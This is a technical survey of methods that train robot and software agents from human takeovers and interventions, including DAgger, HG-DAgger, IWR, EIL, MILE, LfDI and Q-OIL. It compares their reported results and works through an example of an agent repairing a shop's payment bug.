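The bound for plain imitation grows with $T^2$. For 50 turns and an error rate of 1 percent, it allows an extra cost of 25. If each mistake costs only one turn, $u$ is 1 and the new bound allows 0.5. If the engineer needs five turns to put a mistake right, it allows 2.5. But if the agent can delete payment records that nobody can restore, $u$ may be as high as 50, and the bound is 25 again. (The comparison flatters DAgger a little, because a policy may find it harder to keep its error rate at 1 percent on its own messy histories than on the expert's.)

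Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy that satisfies this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. Here $\epsilon$ is the loss of the best single policy on all the histories collected, so it stays high if no available policy can imitate the expert on those histories. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

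### Expert actions only from takeovers

People can rarely supply a label for every step. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second robot task with 20 control steps per second would need 600 labels per run. The labels may also be poor. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that drivers rely on feeling the car respond, so if their steering takes effect only some of the time, they perceive a lag and may overcorrect.

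HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the driver full control from the moment they judge the car to be unsafe until they hand it back. In each round $i$ it keeps only the pairs from those stretches:

$$D_i=\{(h_t,a^*_t): g_t=\text{expert}\}$$

The developer adds the expert's actions during takeovers to an initial set of complete demonstrations and retrains the policy, as in DAgger. HG-DAgger takes no training signal from the turns when the expert driver did not take over. DAgger's performance bound therefore does not apply, because the policy may be making unlabelled errors on those turns.

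Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. All methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert actions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy gained more control. The researchers suspect that perceived lag had made the drivers' labels worse. They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles.

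| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to rank the methods, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. They also used the takeovers to set a threshold for disagreement within the policy, which was an ensemble of networks. They recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever a driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the policy collided 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

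*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method to land a simulated drone on a small platform. A person first demonstrated landings, then watched the drone and overrode it with a joystick when necessary. For the same amount of human interaction, combining the two produced better landings than demonstrations alone and needed 32 percent less data on average.

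### Four ways to train on the bug repair

HG-DAgger's choice is one of four that a developer could make with the record from the online shop.

| Choice | Target on turns 1–12 | Target on turns 13–16 | Target on turns 17–18 | Engineer's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Agent's action | Engineer's action | Agent's action | 22% |
| Expert's part alone | None | Engineer's action | None | 100% |
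| Expert labels at every step | Engineer's action, written down separately | Engineer's action | Engineer's action, written down separately | 100% |
| Weighted mix | Agent's action, weight 1 | Engineer's action, weight 3.5 | Agent's action, weight 1 | 50% |

Training on the whole run mostly teaches the agent to search the checkout code, which takes up twelve of the eighteen turns. Training on only the expert's part provides four good examples of recovery but none of how to begin a repair. Expert labels for every turn would also show the agent that it should open the payment queue on turn 1, but they would require fourteen more decisions from the engineer.

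The weighted mix is *Intervention Weighted Regression* (IWR), from Mandlekar and colleagues. It multiplies the weight of each human action by the ratio of policy actions to human actions, here 14/4 = 3.5, so that both groups have equal total weight. IWR keeps the policy actions because retraining without them can change the robot's behaviour so much that it makes new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. It gives the human actions extra weight because people tend to take over at *bottlenecks*, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works.

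They tested this on two simulated robot tasks, threading a rod through a ring and making coffee. The three methods that used takeovers and the one that used extra full demonstrations all received about the same amount of additional human data.

| Training data | Threading | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Plus full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Plus the human's part of interrupted runs (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
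| Plus whole interrupted runs, unweighted | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Plus whole interrupted runs, weighted (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Each method had collected its data with its own policies, so the researchers also trained all three takeover methods on each final threading dataset. Keeping the robot's actions added 3 to 5 points in every case. Giving human actions extra weight added 7 and 10 points on two of the datasets but only about 1 on the third, which IWR had collected. Part of IWR's lead may therefore come from better data rather than from the weights.

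IWR would suit the bug repair less well than the coffee task. A robot that gets stuck at the coffee machine has usually picked up the pod correctly, so most of its own actions are worth keeping. The software agent was wrong from the start, but IWR would still give its twelve bad turns 43 percent of the weight.

A finer weighting could avoid this. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduces Sirius, a system in which people watch working robots and intervene, while the system keeps training and deploying new policies from the weighted data. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Sirius's weights as approximating human judgements of each sample's value. For the shop, a developer could give turns 17 and 18 full weight and the turns before the takeover almost none. The developer would still have to decide how far back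 the bad stretch goes, and a fixed window of three or four turns would leave most of the wrong search in the data.

### A student that starts and an expert that finishes

Lauffer and colleagues trained software agents on the expert's part alone, with a stronger model as the expert. They call the resulting runs *on-policy expert corrections* and produce them as follows:

1. The student model starts a repair. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert model takes over and finishes it. A program rewrites the history in the expert's format, but nothing tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns.
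2. The researchers discard the run if the final fix fails any test, or if the student finished before the switch.
3. They mask the student's turns and fine-tune the student on the expert's.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives two practical reasons for not using DAgger itself. An expert action that is never executed has no test result, so tests cannot filter out bad actions. Querying the expert separately on every turn also makes it reprocess the whole history each time, whereas a single switch to the expert requires processing it only once.

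Lauffer and colleagues used students with 7 and 32 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on full expert runs. The smaller student's expert was an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the larger student's was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report relative improvements over training on full expert runs of 14 percent for the smaller student and 13 percent for the larger one. The best smaller student fixed 20.8 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 15.2 percent for an earlier model of the same size trained on full expert runs.

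| Data added | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

The final model fixed 20 more of the benchmark's 500 bugs than the model trained on 3,000 expert runs. Its lead over other published models is less certain, because one model of the same size scored 36.4 percent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2 percent.

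In early experiments, a mixture of both kinds of run did better than either kind alone, probably because most corrected runs don't show the expert starting a repair. The researchers also report that later takeovers help more, but the difference could easily be chance. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 fixed 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 percent of bugs, a difference of at most eight bugs.

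### Harm from the student's own successful runs

Lauffer and colleagues tried training on the student's turns as well as the expert's, which might seem safe because all the training runs passed their tests. In a separate experiment, they left out a filter for repetitive runs. They scored the smaller model on SWE-bench Lite, a different set of bugs, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Training | 7 billion parameters, Lite | 32 billion parameters, Verified |
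|---|---|---|
| Before training on corrected runs | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Without masking the student's turns | 17% | 31.8% |
| Without the repetition filter | 11% | 36.4% |

Removing the mask made no difference to the smaller model but eliminated nearly all of the larger one's gain. Similarly, runs that the student had completed successfully by itself helped the smaller model little or not at all and made the larger one much worse.

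There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from a model's own actions. If the model samples an action from its current probabilities and then trains on it, the average gradient is zero:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0$$

Any benefit has to come from keeping only the successful runs. This selection is crude because it gives the same credit to every turn of a successful run, including useless ones. It also gets less accurate during training, as the model becomes less like the version that produced the runs.

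This explains why the student's runs might not help, but not why they do harm. According to GPT-5's classification of the failures, 41 percent of the larger student's unsuccessful submissions before training failed because it had not followed instructions. That share fell to 24 percent after training with the full method, but rose to 47 percent after training without the mask. The unmasked turns may have reinforced the student's tendency not to follow instructions, which the expert's turns would otherwise have corrected.

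The filter removes runs in which the agent takes the same action three times in a row, or calls a file-reading command at least twenty times in a row. Some training bugs are so easy that an agent can fix them even after getting stuck in such a loop, so these runs pass the tests, and their nearly identical turns add up in the loss. The filter removed only 8.5 percent of the smaller student's runs and 3.6 percent of the larger one's, but without it the smaller student did worse than it had before training. Because the student's turns were masked, any loops that counted in the loss must have been in the expert's turns. This is plausible for the smaller student, whose expert was an open model also prone to loops.

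### Expert labels on every turn

Li and colleagues applied DAgger to software agents more directly, with a teacher of 30 billion parameters as the expert. They tried two ways of sharing control:

- In *turn-level mixing*, a random draw on every turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher's probability falls over the course of training.
- In *prefix-level mixing*, the student controls the first part of the run and the teacher controls the rest. The student's part gets longer over the course of training.

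In both cases, the program queries the teacher for an action on every turn, including those on which the student acts, and only the teacher's actions are training targets. If the student edits the checkout code on turn 12 when the teacher would have opened the payment queue, the edit stays in the history, but the student is trained to open the queue on that turn.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
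|---|---|---|
| SFT on full teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Prefix-level mixing | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The scores are for the 466 bugs of SWE-bench Verified that the researchers could run. The smaller student fixed about 20 more bugs with turn-level mixing than with SFT, and the larger one fixed about 30 more. Prefix-level mixing, which is more similar to Lauffer and colleagues' method, led to smaller gains. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that turn-level mixing lets the teacher step in and out many times in one run, so the data contain more kinds of partly wrong history.

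Mixing helped most clearly early in training, when a weak student working alone often gets stuck. After 3,000 training samples, the smaller student fixed 20 percent of 100 bugs with either kind of mixing, compared with 13 percent after on-policy distillation. With more data, turn-level mixing reached 26 percent, while SFT peaked at 20 percent and then fell to 19 percent.

The divergence measurements are also consistent with this. On histories the student reached by itself, its divergence from the teacher rose again late in SFT, but with either kind of mixing it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

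Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the smaller student's failures by type. The table converts the published figures into shares of all bugs.

| Outcome | SFT | Prefix-level mixing | Turn-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 23% | 25% | 27% |
| Wrong solution | 42% | 48% | 45% |
| Edited the wrong file | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| Syntax or runtime error | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Nothing submitted | 2% | 3% | 2% |

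Compared with SFT, both kinds of mixing made the student less likely to edit the wrong file or submit code that crashed, but more likely to submit a wrong solution. The increase in wrong solutions cancelled about half of the improvement in the other two categories with turn-level mixing, and most of it with prefix-level mixing. The training seems to have helped more with finding the right place to edit and writing code that runs than with understanding the bug.

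The students in this study received a teacher's action for every turn they took, so the study does not test learning from rare interventions. Labeling every turn is feasible with an inexpensive model as the teacher but not with a senior engineer. The study is better evidence for the value of expert actions on the student's histories than for what a few takeovers can achieve.

### Correcting only the first error

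Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* that labelling every step suits language agents badly, because many actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. An expert who has to label each action as it is taken lacks this information. They add that DAgger treats every label as correct, although a teacher model also makes mistakes.

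In the SCoRe method, the student finishes its run before the teacher reads it. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest error and replaces that one step, and the student continues from there. The teacher can do this up to five times. The run enters the training set only if it succeeds, which filters out most bad corrections. In the bug repair, the teacher might replace the student's decision on turn 1 to open the checkout code, and the student would then attempt the rest of the repair itself.

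The tests of SCoRe used a student model with 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 72 billion, on mathematics problems and questions that required web searches. Across eight benchmarks, the student averaged 43.0 after supervised fine-tuning on full teacher runs and 46.1 when the fine-tuning data included corrected runs. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1, and accounted for two thirds of the total gain over 43.0. In this stage, the student started just before its original error and earned a partial reward for making the same correction as the teacher.

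SCoRe trains on the whole corrected run, most of which the student wrote, whereas Lauffer and colleagues found that the student's turns must be masked. These results may not conflict, because SCoRe's teacher replaced the errors it found, while Lauffer and colleagues switched at random and could leave 29 turns of fruitless searching in the prefix. SCoRe's runs were also short, and its student was about the size at which removing the mask had made no difference. Masking is probably the safer choice when nobody has checked the student's turns.

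The objection to DAgger is only partly convincing. An expert can suggest a good next action without knowing whether the student's last one was a mistake, and turn-level mixing worked well on long software tasks. Neither study compares SCoRe with DAgger directly.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues also prove that the student's extra errors grow only in proportion to the length of the run. Their proof assumes a low error rate on the student's own histories, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. It also assigns each wrong action a fixed loss of 1, which corresponds to $u=1$ in DAgger's bound and leaves out lasting damage. SCoRe has a related practical limit, since the student must be able to return to the moment before its error. This is possible with a mathematics problem or a copy of the shop's code, but not after payment records have been deleted.

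### Credit on either side of a takeover

When training also uses the outcome of a run, a takeover makes it unclear whose actions led to that outcome. If training credits all eighteen turns for the successful repair of the online shop, the agent learns that editing the checkout code leads to success. If the repair had failed after the engineer returned control, training would also have penalized the engineer's good actions.

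Fang and colleagues address this in a method for robots called HABC. It divides each run at the points where control changed hands:

- The robot's actions before the last takeover receive no outcome label.
- The human's actions receive no outcome label either, but the robot imitates them.
- The robot's actions after the last takeover receive the label "success" or "failure".

In the bug repair, only turns 17 and 18 would count as the agent's success. The agent doesn't deserve much credit for those either, since the engineer had already fixed the bug. HABC allows for this by asking how much each action changed the robot's prospects. One network estimates the probability $p$ of success from the current situation, and another estimates how many steps remain. From these, HABC calculates two quantities for each action. $A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success, and $A_e$ is the drop in the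 expected number of remaining steps, minus the one step just taken. In successful runs, an action's weight before rescaling is

$$g=1+\tanh\big((1-p)A_v+pA_e\big).$$

For example, if success is unlikely ($p=0.2$), a new grip that raises the log-odds by 1 but leaves the expected number of steps unchanged, so that $A_e=-1$, gets a weight of about 1.5. If success is likely ($p=0.9$), a wasted step that doesn't change the odds gets a weight of about 0.3. The robot's actions in failed runs get a weight of zero in imitation but still help train the first network.

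The researchers tested HABC on three tasks with a two-armed robot, using 50 trials per result.

| Task | SFT | HABC, first stage | HABC, best later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill and close a pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Pack and close a snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The robot had received 200 demonstrations per task before SFT. It then practised in rounds of 100 runs, and a person took over in about half of the runs that were failing. The last column reports the best version from further rounds, so it is not a fair comparison with SFT, which used none of this practice.

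A baseline modelled on HG-DAgger used equal shares of demonstrations and takeovers as training data and left out the robot's own actions. It did worse than SFT on the pencil pouch and snack bag tasks, which Fang and colleagues attribute to too many examples from situations that required a takeover. The result is consistent with Mandlekar and colleagues' reason for keeping the robot's actions, and with the finding that mixtures of corrected runs and full expert runs worked best for software agents.

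The tests do not isolate the effect of the rule for assigning credit. The closest competing method to HABC ignored the takeover boundaries, but it also discarded most of the robot's actions with a hard threshold, whereas HABC used gradual weights. Either difference could explain the gap between their results. The rule also needs an accurate record of who was in control. If the engineer had repaired the payment queue from another computer and the log had omitted the repair, the rule would have credited the agent with it.

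## What the timing and absence of interventions reveal

HG-DAgger learns only from what the engineer did on turns 13 to 16. But the engineer also chose to leave the agent alone on each of the twelve turns before that. If the engineer was watching, each of those choices is some evidence that the agent's action was tolerable, and the takeover on turn 13 is evidence that something no longer was. The engineer does no extra work to provide this evidence. IWR and Sirius use it only loosely, through the weight they give the agent's own actions.

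### Good enough and not good enough

*Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL; Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes a supervisor who regards some actions as good enough. The supervisor does nothing while the robot keeps to those actions, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it departs from them.

The robot learns a cost $C(h,a)$ for taking action $a$ after history $h$, and always takes the action with the lowest cost. The supervisor's behaviour puts three kinds of constraint on this cost, with a fixed threshold $B$:

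- An action that the supervisor let pass should have $C(h,a)\le B$.
- An action shortly before a takeover should have $C(h,a)>B$.
- During a takeover, the expert's action should cost less than every alternative.

Training penalises each violation by its size. For an action that the supervisor let pass, the loss is $\max(0,\,C(h,a)-B)$, and for one shortly before a takeover it is $\max(0,\,B-C(h,a))$. Suppose $B=0$ and the agent's first action, reading the bug report, has a cost of 0.4. The engineer let it pass, so the loss is 0.4 and training lowers the cost. Once the cost reaches zero, the loss is zero. Silence therefore teaches the agent that an action is acceptable, but not that it is the best one. SFT on the same turn would keep pushing the action's probability towards 1.

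The second constraint corrects a flaw in HG-DAgger, which Spencer and colleagues illustrate with a small artificial problem. At the start, the learner can go right, which is safe, or left, to a place where the expert always takes over and demonstrates a recovery. A policy that goes left and then copies the recovery perfectly has zero loss under HG-DAgger, even though the expert has to take over in every run. EIL also penalises the step to the left.

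The developer must choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15, which was how far ahead their robot car planned. With a window of four turns, EIL would count turns 1 to 8 of the bug repair as good enough.

They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car learning a sharp right turn under a human supervisor. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car stopped colliding, and how jerky its steering was after 24 rounds.

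| Method | Expert's steps | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger needed fewer steps, but its car weaved, probably because it trained mostly on abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which the supervisor did not intervene. EIL learned fastest in simulation, but the simulated expert was a program that followed exactly the rule EIL assumes.

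In simulation, the researchers also varied how strict the expert was. An intermediate threshold for intervening worked best, because a very strict expert kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from and a very lenient one gave it almost no feedback. In another simulated driving task, where the expert often scored similar-looking situations very differently, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

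### The probability of a takeover

A real supervisor has no exact threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the takeover as a matter of probability. In their model, people step in when their own action looks better than the one they expect from the robot, by more than the effort of taking over. They have to rely on an expectation because the robot doesn't announce its next action. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the value of an action, $\hat\pi$ the human's mental model of the robot, and $c$ the effort. If the human would choose action $a$, then

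$$P(\text{takeover}\mid h,a)=\Phi\big(Q(h,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(h,a')]-c\big).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the probability is one half when the gain equals the effort. This is a *probit* model, which is equivalent to adding normally distributed noise to the human's comparison of gain and effort.

The developer does not know $Q$, but can remove it by assuming that the human is a noisy expert who chooses actions with probability

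$$\pi_h(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(h,b)}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log\pi_h(a\mid h)-\log\pi_h(a'\mid h)=Q(h,a)-Q(h,a').$$

Substituting this and averaging over the actions the human might choose gives

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\log\pi_h(a\mid h)-\log\pi_h(a'\mid h)]-c\big)\Big].$$

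The formula now contains only policies, which neural networks can represent. With $c=1$, an expected log-ratio of 2 gives $\Phi(1)$, an 84 percent chance of takeover, and a log-ratio of 0.2 gives $\Phi(-0.8)$, or 21 percent. Suppose that on turn 13 of the bug repair, the engineer is sure the agent will edit the checkout code again.

| What the engineer would do | Probability | Log-ratio to the checkout edit | Chance of takeover |
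|---|---|---|---|
| Open the payment queue | 0.74 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Open the server log | 0.16 | 0.47 | 30% |
| Edit the checkout code | 0.10 | 0 | 16% |

The probability-weighted average is 69 percent. The last row shows that the engineer sometimes takes over just to do what the agent was about to do, which is an oddity of the model. A higher effort relative to the noise would make this rarer.

### A loss for whether and how the human acts

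During training, the robot's own policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of the human's policy $\pi_h$, and a second network learns the mental model $\hat\pi$. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability of a takeover at step $t$, and let $g_t$ be 1 if the human was in control and 0 otherwise. For continuous actions such as arm movements, the loss is $J=\lambda J_1+(1-\lambda)J_2$, where

$$J_1=-\frac1N\sum_t\big[g_t\log p_t+(1-g_t)\log(1-p_t)\big],$$

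$$J_2=-\frac1N\sum_{t:\,g_t=1}\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid h_t).$$

Korkmaz and Bıyık set $\lambda$ to 0.5. $J_2$ is ordinary SFT on the takeovers, as in HG-DAgger. $J_1$ scores whether the human intervened, and it is the only term through which the absence of an intervention affects the policy. When actions come from a short list, they use a single log loss with "no intervention" as an extra class, much as Mozannar and Sontag add a class for deferral.

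Suppose the engineer had stayed silent on turn 13, when the model predicted a 69 percent chance of takeover. The loss for that turn would be $-\log0.31$, or 1.17. Training can reduce this loss by making the policy favour the checkout edit, as if the engineer had approved of it, or by changing the mental model, as if the engineer had expected the agent to do something more sensible. A silent turn fits both explanations. Korkmaz and Bıyık limit the ambiguity by showing supervisors three runs of the robot beforehand and using the same runs to start training the mental model.

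### Tests of MILE

The simulations covered landing a spacecraft and three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. They compared MILE with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius, a plain network that imitated the interventions, and RLIF, a reinforcement-learning method that uses interventions as its reward signal. All methods started from the same weak policy and received about the same number of interventions. MILE did best on the drawer and button tasks and tied for best on the other two. On the drawer and peg tasks, when training proceeded in rounds of one run each, MILE matched the expert's success rate within ten rounds, while the others mostly did not.

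However, the simulated humans used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so the simulations show that the method can exploit this pattern of behaviour, but not whether real people follow it. MILE's advantage on the drawer task also shrank when the imitation methods received a few complete expert demonstrations.

The test with a real robot arm and a real person is better evidence. The robot had to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole, which its initial policy could not do. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, MILE succeeded 80 percent of the time, while the other imitation methods hardly improved. In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task and controlled the robot 30 to 40 percent of the time. MILE's formula predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. Most participants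 rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, but they did not rate policies from the competing methods.

The effort $c$ is only a loose measure of a person's effort, because Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned it for each task, from 3 for the spacecraft to 150 for the button. They also changed the standard deviation of the noise, from 1 to 200. They acknowledge that the formula depends only on the current situation, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

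### What late takeovers teach

If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but may not learn how to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of such delays on a simulated humanoid, training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data. The policy earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. The supervisor was an expert program, so the researchers could control the delays.

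Delays also make EIL's window hard to choose, because a short window misses the original error and a long one labels good actions as bad. EIL performed poorly when Zhu and colleagues labeled all of the last 30 steps as bad.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the supervisor adds up the errors of the last 30 steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$. An attentive supervisor has a low tolerance and a distracted one a high tolerance. After each takeover, the supervisor grades how late it was:

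1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. The agent had made a serious mistake and would have crashed within ten steps, slowed down badly or missed a clear chance to finish.
3. The agent was about to fail unless someone acted immediately.
4. The agent had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save the run.

The tolerance grades allow comparisons between 30-step segments. If a segment ended in a takeover at a tolerance of 2, its errors must have added up to more than 2. If another segment passed without a takeover at a tolerance of 1, its errors added up to at most 1, so the first segment must be worse. If the second segment's tolerance had been 3, the method would not rank the two, because a lenient supervisor may have let worse errors pass.

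A network then learns a cost for each single action such that the segment totals $K_i$ and $K_j$ agree with these comparisons:

$$P(\text{segment } i \text{ is worse})=\frac{e^{K_i}}{e^{K_i}+e^{K_j}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 88 percent. Nobody has to identify which action was at fault. An action that is equally common in both kinds of segment raises both totals and doesn't help tell them apart, so the highest penalties should go to actions that occur mainly before takeovers. In software repairs, opening a file would probably keep a low penalty, while editing code before reproducing the bug might get a high one.

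The comparisons alone don't constrain the cost enough, so Zhu and colleagues also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to keep the cost of its actions low in every situation and to imitate the expert during takeovers.

They tested this in driving simulations with human supervisors. "Failed" includes collisions, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side. The third row shows a baseline that learned from direct human judgements of which of two segments was better.

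| Method | Highway: distance | Failed | Roundabout: completed | Failed | Intersection: completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Human comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

EIL did badly on the highway because it treated everything outside the window as good, which is too optimistic when supervisors react late. LfDI has the advantage of the supervisors' grades, which HG-DAgger and EIL don't use. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the grades with the tolerance they had asked supervisors to aim for, LfDI's distance fell to 706 and its failure rate rose to 58 percent, which is still better than the alternatives. But the highway experiment used more than 2,200 takeovers, far more than a senior engineer is likely to provide.

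### Stalled progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people seem to react to something other than each bad action, so late takeovers may be more than a nuisance caused by slow reactions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. For comparison, the researchers trained a value function $V^*$ that estimates how close the robot is to success.

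People tended to take over after $V^*$ had stopped rising or had fallen for a while. The robot's current action, relative to the best available action, was about equally good whether or not the person was taking over. A simple model captures this timing with one probability of takeover when the progress $V^*(h_t)-V^*(h_{t-k})$ over the last $k$ steps is below a threshold and another when it is not. The table compares alarms from three rules on held-out data.

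| Rule | Alarms that were right | Takeovers it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |
| Current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress is poor | 18% | 61% |

Progress predicts takeovers better, but still weakly. In 1,000 steps with 84 takeovers, the progress rule would raise about 290 alarms, of which about 51 would be correct. Most stalls therefore pass without a takeover. MILE's formula was not one of these rules, but it is open to the same criticism because it focuses on the next action.

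According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. This weakens the finding, because they may have been instructed to intervene in those cases, and the result would then partly reflect the instructions.

The rule that decides when a simulated supervisor intervenes also affects which learning method appears best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise the training of six methods and ranked the methods by final success. A simulated supervisor that reacted to poor progress produced the same ranking, but one that reacted to poor actions produced a different ranking, which favoured HG-DAgger. Simulations such as those for MILE and EIL may therefore poorly predict how the methods would compare under real supervisors.

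A larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), points the same way. It analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who could push a robot arm aside as it placed blocks in holes. A model using seven features of the arm's movement predicted the corrections better than one using only path efficiency. The researchers conclude that people judge the whole path so far, not just the present moment. This is plausible, but both models had access to the whole path, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of history.

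Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. For earlier corrections, combining the timing with the first push gave a better estimate of the intended hole than the push alone. Once the person let go of the arm, its position showed which hole they intended, and the timing added no further information.

In the bug repair, the engineer may have stepped in on turn 13 because twelve turns had passed without progress, not because the edit on turn 12 was worse than the earlier actions. If so, a method that mostly blames the last few actions would teach the agent the wrong lesson, and treating turns 1 to 8 as approved would add to the error.

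### Imperfect corrections

EIL and MILE both train the policy to copy what people do after they take over. In the data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30 percent of the takeovers left the robot further from success than before. These figures rely on a learned value function, which may underrate strategies that were rare in its training data.

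Q-OIL therefore treats takeovers as hints. It uses reinforcement learning and adds a small bonus to the reward for each step of a takeover, so that the policy explores in the direction the person chose. But the value of an action normally includes the discounted value of what follows, so a bonus on turn 13 would also reward the edit on turn 12, just before the engineer took over. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates. The first guides the policy and includes the bonus for the current step, but takes its estimate of future value from the second, which contains no bonuses. The credit rule of Fang and colleagues guards against a similar problem.

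The researchers compared Q-OIL with a version without the bonus on two tasks for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten trials with Q-OIL, compared with three of ten without the bonus. People also spent less of the training time in control with Q-OIL.

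### What silence cannot show

All of this assumes the expert was watching. Suppose that 30 percent of the agent's actions are bad, and that an attentive engineer takes over after 84 percent of the bad ones and 21 percent of the others. The table shows the probability that an action was bad when the engineer did not take over.

| Share of the time the engineer is watching | Chance that an unchallenged action is bad |
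|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 29% |

If the engineer rarely looks, the absence of a takeover hardly changes the initial 30 percent. A developer could extend MILE by multiplying its takeover probability by the chance that the person is watching, but would need a way to measure that chance. It can be hard to tell from the takeovers alone whether an engineer is inattentive or finds taking over a great effort.

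Even an explicit approval can provide almost no evidence that an action is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a company test in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of a coding agent's clearly dangerous commands. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Some people rarely intervene as a matter of habit. Guo and colleagues sorted their twenty web users into four styles of supervision, one of which they call "hands-off". They left this group out when training their model to predict interventions, because the group's data contained none. EIL would have counted every action in those runs as good enough. The other users' interventions were also hard to predict. The best model was right on 85.3 percent of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention, but it did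 correctly predict some interventions.

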